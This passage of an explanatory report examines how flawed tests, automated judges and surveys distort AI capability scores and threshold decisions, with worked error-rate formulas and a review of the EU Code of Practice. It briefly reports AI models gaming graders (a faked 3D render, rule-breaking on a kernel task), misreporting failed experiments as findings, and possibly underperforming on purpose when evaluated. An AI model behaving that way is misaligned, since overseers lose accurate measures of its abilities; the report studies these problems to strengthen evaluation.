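The first three models rank in the opposite order on the two measures. Gemini 3.7 Flash produces working code most often of the five, but it ranks below GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on tasteful solves. The quality standard is not especially high. Ehrenberg compares it to scoring above a D on a scale from A to F.

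Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing AI models, so a benchmark that exposes the models' weaknesses also advertises the company's services. Snorkel has published half of the benchmark's tasks, so outsiders can check those.

### Experts who grade by hand

Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do, and people grade the results. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as research design, graphic design and building interactive data tools. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

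The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch AI would reject or send back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones, so they didn't necessarily do 65% of the job.

Expert reviewers can catch serious errors that automated tests may miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the program ran and produced a report could easily have passed this work. For a company assessing whether a model can do AI research, this error is far more serious than untidy code.

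The October average excludes basic chart-making, which Epoch AI removed because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If all tasks counted equally and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on the removed one, its average would have been about 68%. The effect is small, but it would grow if Epoch AI kept removing tasks as models mastered them.

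*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Hand grading therefore showed a difference that the index did not, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

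Epoch AI doesn't sell a coding agent, so it has less commercial interest in the outcome than Cognition or Snorkel AI. But its staff are judging systems that might replace them, and its standards are those of one small organisation.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Hand grading is too expensive for most benchmarks, so both FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench leave some decisions to language models. An anonymous note, *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, reports that a GPT-5-based grader of complex professional work agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other on only 71%, so the grader was nearly as consistent with them as another expert.

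The averages hide two problems. Agreement was highest on work by weaker models, which is easier to distinguish from human work, so a judge may be least reliable for the most capable models. The grader also agreed less with the experts when it assessed strong models from OpenAI, the company that made it, a pattern described in the note as self-bias. Hong found a similar tendency at Epoch AI, where models preferred their own output to better human work.

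The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tried to build an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the judge as an agent that opens the AI's work and a professional's work in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center calibrated the judge on earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

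In one of the projects, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a building and pictures rendered from it. The 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, but GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from the 3D model. A judge that looked only at the picture would have accepted work that a client would reject as soon as they opened the 3D model.

Evaluators can estimate α and β for a judge, as they can for a set of tests, by having people regrade a random sample of its decisions. The sample has to include decisions about the newest models, and evaluators should calculate the rates separately for models from the judge's own developer.

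## When test error changes a threshold decision

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 tasks (47%) in Anthropic's hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's cut-off was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, so the model finished two tasks short. If three of the 24 tasks it failed had been impossible, it would have solved exactly half of the others, so a handful of bad tasks would be enough to decide the result. Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges later flagged 26 of the 45 tasks as over-strict. A flag doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because Opus failed only 24 tasks and so must have passed at least two of the flagged ones.

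Test error does harm when it changes a conclusion that determines the safeguards. In this case, a wrong verdict would have changed little. The cut-off marked a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, which is below AI R&D-4. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security standard (the third of its AI Safety Levels) at least nearly in place by the time a model reached that checkpoint, and it released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 anyway.

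### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling a threshold out means concluding from the evidence that a model has not reached it, and ruling it in means concluding that the model has. The two conclusions are vulnerable to opposite errors.

If a company offers a low score as reassurance, false rejection weakens its case because the model may have done work that the tests wrongly failed. False acceptance doesn't, because if a model scores below 50% even when the tests credit some of its wrong patches, its true success rate is lower still. If the company instead offers a high score as proof of danger, false acceptance weakens its case and false rejection strengthens it.

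Evaluators therefore need an upper limit on β, the false-rejection rate, to rule a threshold out, and an upper limit on α, the false-acceptance rate, to rule it in. Auditing only a model's failures gives a maximum for the number of tasks it really solved, which is what ruling out requires, though it is a bad way to correct a score. For Opus 4.5, this meant checking its work on 24 tasks, which would have cost about $2,400 at the roughly $100 per task that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* estimates for human review.

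Anthropic designed one of its internal suites of research tasks so that a score below 0.6 rules out AI R&D-4, while a higher score only calls for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic also tests several snapshots of a model saved during training and counts the best score. The best of several scores is partly luck, so this practice makes a low result more convincing and a high one less so.

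Even with sound tests, evaluators can wrongly rule out a dangerous capability if the model underperforms on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

### A cut-off of 50% on 45 tasks

Suppose a company has 45 hard tasks and wants to know whether a model can do more than half of them. The model can in fact do 70%, but two fifths of the tasks have tests that reject every solution. If the broken tasks are as difficult as the rest, its expected score is:

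    0.7 × 0.6 = 42%

The company rules out a model that is well past the cut-off.

Now suppose that every task is passable but the tests accept a fifth of wrong patches. Another model can do 40% of the tasks, or 18. Of its 27 wrong patches, about five pass, and its expected score is:

    0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%

This time the company rules in a model that falls clearly short.

Chance adds to the error. With one attempt at each of 45 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The table shows how often each model would score on the wrong side of the cut-off, assuming the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones.

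| Model's true success rate | Tests | Expected score | Chance of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Sound | 70% | Under 1% |
| 70% | Two fifths of tasks unpassable | 42% | 86% |
| 40% | Sound | 40% | 9% |
| 40% | A fifth of wrong patches pass | 52% | 61% |

The company would usually be right about both models with sound tests and wrong with the flawed ones. Running each task ten times, as in Anthropic's procedure, reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but does not reduce the bias. It also can't remove the uncertainty from having only 45 tasks. If a model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the standard error is still 7 points after ten trials.

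The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it changes the decision. If two fifths of the tasks are unpassable, a model that can do 95% of the work scores 57%. That 38-point error is the largest in this example, but it doesn't change the decision because the score is still above the 50% cut-off. A model that can do 20% of the work scores 12%, and the company correctly rules it out. The broken tasks cause a wrong decision only for models whose true success rate is between 50% and 83%. Tests that accept a fifth of wrong patches do so only for models between 37.5% and 50%. An audit is therefore most useful when a score is close enough to the cut-off that changing a few verdicts could change the decision.

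### From one score to a range

Evaluators rarely know α and β exactly, but they may be able to set limits on them. The highest true success rate consistent with a score q assumes that the tests never accept wrong work and reject as much correct work as they plausibly could. The lowest assumes the reverse:

    highest = q / (1 − largest β)
    lowest  = (q − largest α) / (1 − largest α)

If β could be as high as 40% and α as high as 20%, a score of 42% means a true rate between 27.5% and 70%, and a score of 52% means one between 40% and 87%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither score is enough to determine whether the true rate reaches 50%. A score of 25% is enough, because it means a true rate between 6% and 42%.

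The same formulas show which scores are decisive for a cut-off of 50%.

| Largest β | Largest α | Rule out below | Rule in above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 45% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 60% |

Sampling error widens the undecided zone further. In the last row, a company that wanted 95% confidence in either conclusion would need its model to pass at most 8 of the 45 tasks or at least 33. Passing 9 to 32 tasks (20% to 71%) would support neither conclusion at that confidence level.

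By the first formula, Opus 4.5's score of 47% can rule out a true rate of 50% only if β is below 7%, even before allowing for chance. A β that low is doubtful, because OpenAI found material flaws in more than half of the difficult Verified tasks it audited, and a company setting a demanding cut-off is most likely to choose the tasks that take engineers longest.

### What each mistake costs

A company that wrongly concludes its model is below a threshold may release or use a dangerous model without adequate protection. If it wrongly concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it pays for safeguards it didn't need and may withhold a useful product. OpenAI says flawed evaluations can distort research priorities, so a false alarm might also draw safety researchers away from more urgent problems.

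These costs are rarely equal. If M is the cost of missing a dangerous model, F is the cost of a false alarm and P is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, then safeguards are worth applying when:

    P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once P, the probability that the model is past the cut-off, exceeds 10%. Suppose that a model scores 42% against a cut-off of 50%. The evaluators think there is a 30% chance that two fifths of the tasks are unpassable, and a 70% chance that the tests are sound. If two fifths are unpassable, the model passed 70% of the remaining tasks, which puts it past the cut-off. Ignoring random variation in the score, P is therefore 30%, and the company should apply the safeguards even though the model is probably below the cut-off.

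When a safeguard is not too burdensome, a company can avoid a close call by applying it whether or not the model has reached the threshold. If a model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic must argue in writing that the risk from the model pursuing misaligned goals is acceptable. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic committed to writing such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and said that it no longer expected its AI R&D-4 evaluations to be "load-bearing". The safeguards then depend less on a doubtful score and more on the quality of the written argument. This approach is much less attractive when the safeguard is to keep a model off the market.

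### Scores as one piece of evidence

METR found a large gap between passing SWE-bench Verified's tests and satisfying maintainers, but it still advises people who forecast AI progress to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, though not a decisive one. AI developers mostly say they use benchmarks this way too. OpenAI, for example, compares a debugging score with an "indicative threshold".

The advice to combine several pieces of evidence makes sense if they go wrong for different reasons. If three independent indicators each point to the wrong conclusion 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both take their tests from old pull requests, so if faulty tests distort a model's score on one, they will probably distort its score on the other. A second benchmark of the same kind therefore adds less evidence than an expert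 trial would.

Evaluators can also compare one model with another instead of with a fixed number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Comparisons remove some test error because both models face the same broken tasks, but they can still be misleading if one model behaves differently, for example by taking fewer shortcuts, as Claude Fable 5.1 did.

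The main weakness of weighing many indicators is that a company can explain away any one of them unless it decides the weights in advance. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Unlike a fixed cut-off, an overall assessment can take account of faulty tests, but outsiders will find it harder to tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

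### Dropping a flawed benchmark

In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A reader who sees a percentage in a safety case can't tell that a quarter of the tasks may have been impossible to pass. OpenAI also argues that AI models have made such flaws much easier to find, which gives developers less excuse to rely on unchecked tests.

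The argument is strongest when the cut-off is near the highest score that broken tasks allow. Even a badly flawed benchmark can show that a model exceeds a lower cut-off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73% on SWE-Bench Pro after Cursor blocked access to the project history and most of the internet. Its true success rate is therefore above 50% unless the tests accept about 46% or more of its wrong patches. The only direct estimate of that share, from Datacurve, is 8.5%. Some of the passes may still have come from memory, which no limit on the share of wrong patches accepted would account for.

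Replacing a benchmark also replaces measured error rates with unmeasured ones, as happened when OpenAI switched from Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. When it announced the switch, OpenAI also called for more privately written benchmarks, citing GDPval, for which experts write tasks in their own fields and trained reviewers grade the solutions as a whole. Ganhotra's objection that outsiders cannot check private benchmarks still applies.

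### Surveys, observed speed-ups and internal tasks

Another option is to measure a model's effect on research or its ability to replace a researcher, which is what the thresholds describe. Anthropic suggests that a representative set of test tasks could cost more and be less informative than observing how its own staff work with a model.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff, mostly from among the heaviest users of its coding tool, to spend more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would rule out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half believed the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 believed it could, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or twofold. The mean was 220%, or 3.2-fold, so the results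 would not have met the rule-out standard if Anthropic had used the mean instead of the median.

Anthropic relied mainly on a similar survey of 16 staff for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

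Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, although one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but considered these follow-ups a possible source of bias. Rechecking only the alarming answers, like rerunning only failed tests, can move the result in only one direction.

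METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its maintainer study, METR recalls its early 2025 finding that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52% of Verified issues. The result is a reason for caution about benchmarks as well as surveys, and it supports measuring speed directly.

But direct measurements tend to arrive late. A company can observe how much a model speeds up research only after its researchers have started using it, and by then some of the risk already exists. Another reason METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 was that the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That evidence could not have informed the decision to release the model. METR recommends also tracking earlier signs, such as the efficiency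 of AI algorithms and spending on research inputs.

Internal tasks can be closer to real research than public benchmarks, but their graders also make mistakes. Anthropic stopped using two versions of a kernel-speedup task because recent models often broke the rules and the grader did not reject the results. The test set-up had encouraged this with repeated prompts asking whether the model could do more. The scores therefore reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions.

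Outsiders learned of this fault only because Anthropic disclosed it. Independent review helps, but the company sets its terms. For its review of the Opus 4.6 assessment, METR saw non-public documents under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of its own evaluations of the model, so graded tasks remained part of the evidence even where expert judgement had formally replaced them.

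### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

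The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires model evaluations in a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can repeat the evaluations and get consistent results. Lighter automated checks during development don't have to meet this standard.

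The chapter does not mention hidden tests that reject correct code or accept wrong code, but internal validity plainly covers both. It suggests ways of demonstrating this quality that would catch many of the faults found in coding benchmarks:

- using large enough samples
- keeping test data out of training
- repeating evaluations in different environments
- inspecting what the model did in detail
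- reporting how far human annotators agreed

Several provisions guard mainly against underestimating a model. Evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs that might "lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The chapter has no matching instruction about bugs that raise scores. Companies must also include a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, such as the accuracy of similar past assessments. In the worked example, a company would then rule out only models that score below 30%, rather than below 50%. But the Code does not say how large the margin should be or how to calculate it, so a company could comply with a margin that is too small for its tests.

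A company must tell the EU's AI Office how it scored each evaluation and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, five samples have a 59% chance of including none of the errors. The AI Office can ask for more, and with 50 samples the chance falls to 0.5%. Reviewers would also need to see the hidden tests to recognise many of the errors.

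The Future of Life Institute text generally requires independent outside evaluators as well, unless a company has searched and found none who are qualified. It also requires a company to update its report if it has reason to believe its risk assessment is materially inaccurate. If a company had relied on SWE-Bench Pro, an audit like OpenAI's could give it that reason.

The Code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. Broken tasks could make this condition too easy to meet. If both models pass nearly every task that can be passed, they get almost the same score, even if the new one is much more capable. Under the Code, companies should allow for measurement error here too, but a margin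 on the score can't reveal a difference the tests can't detect.
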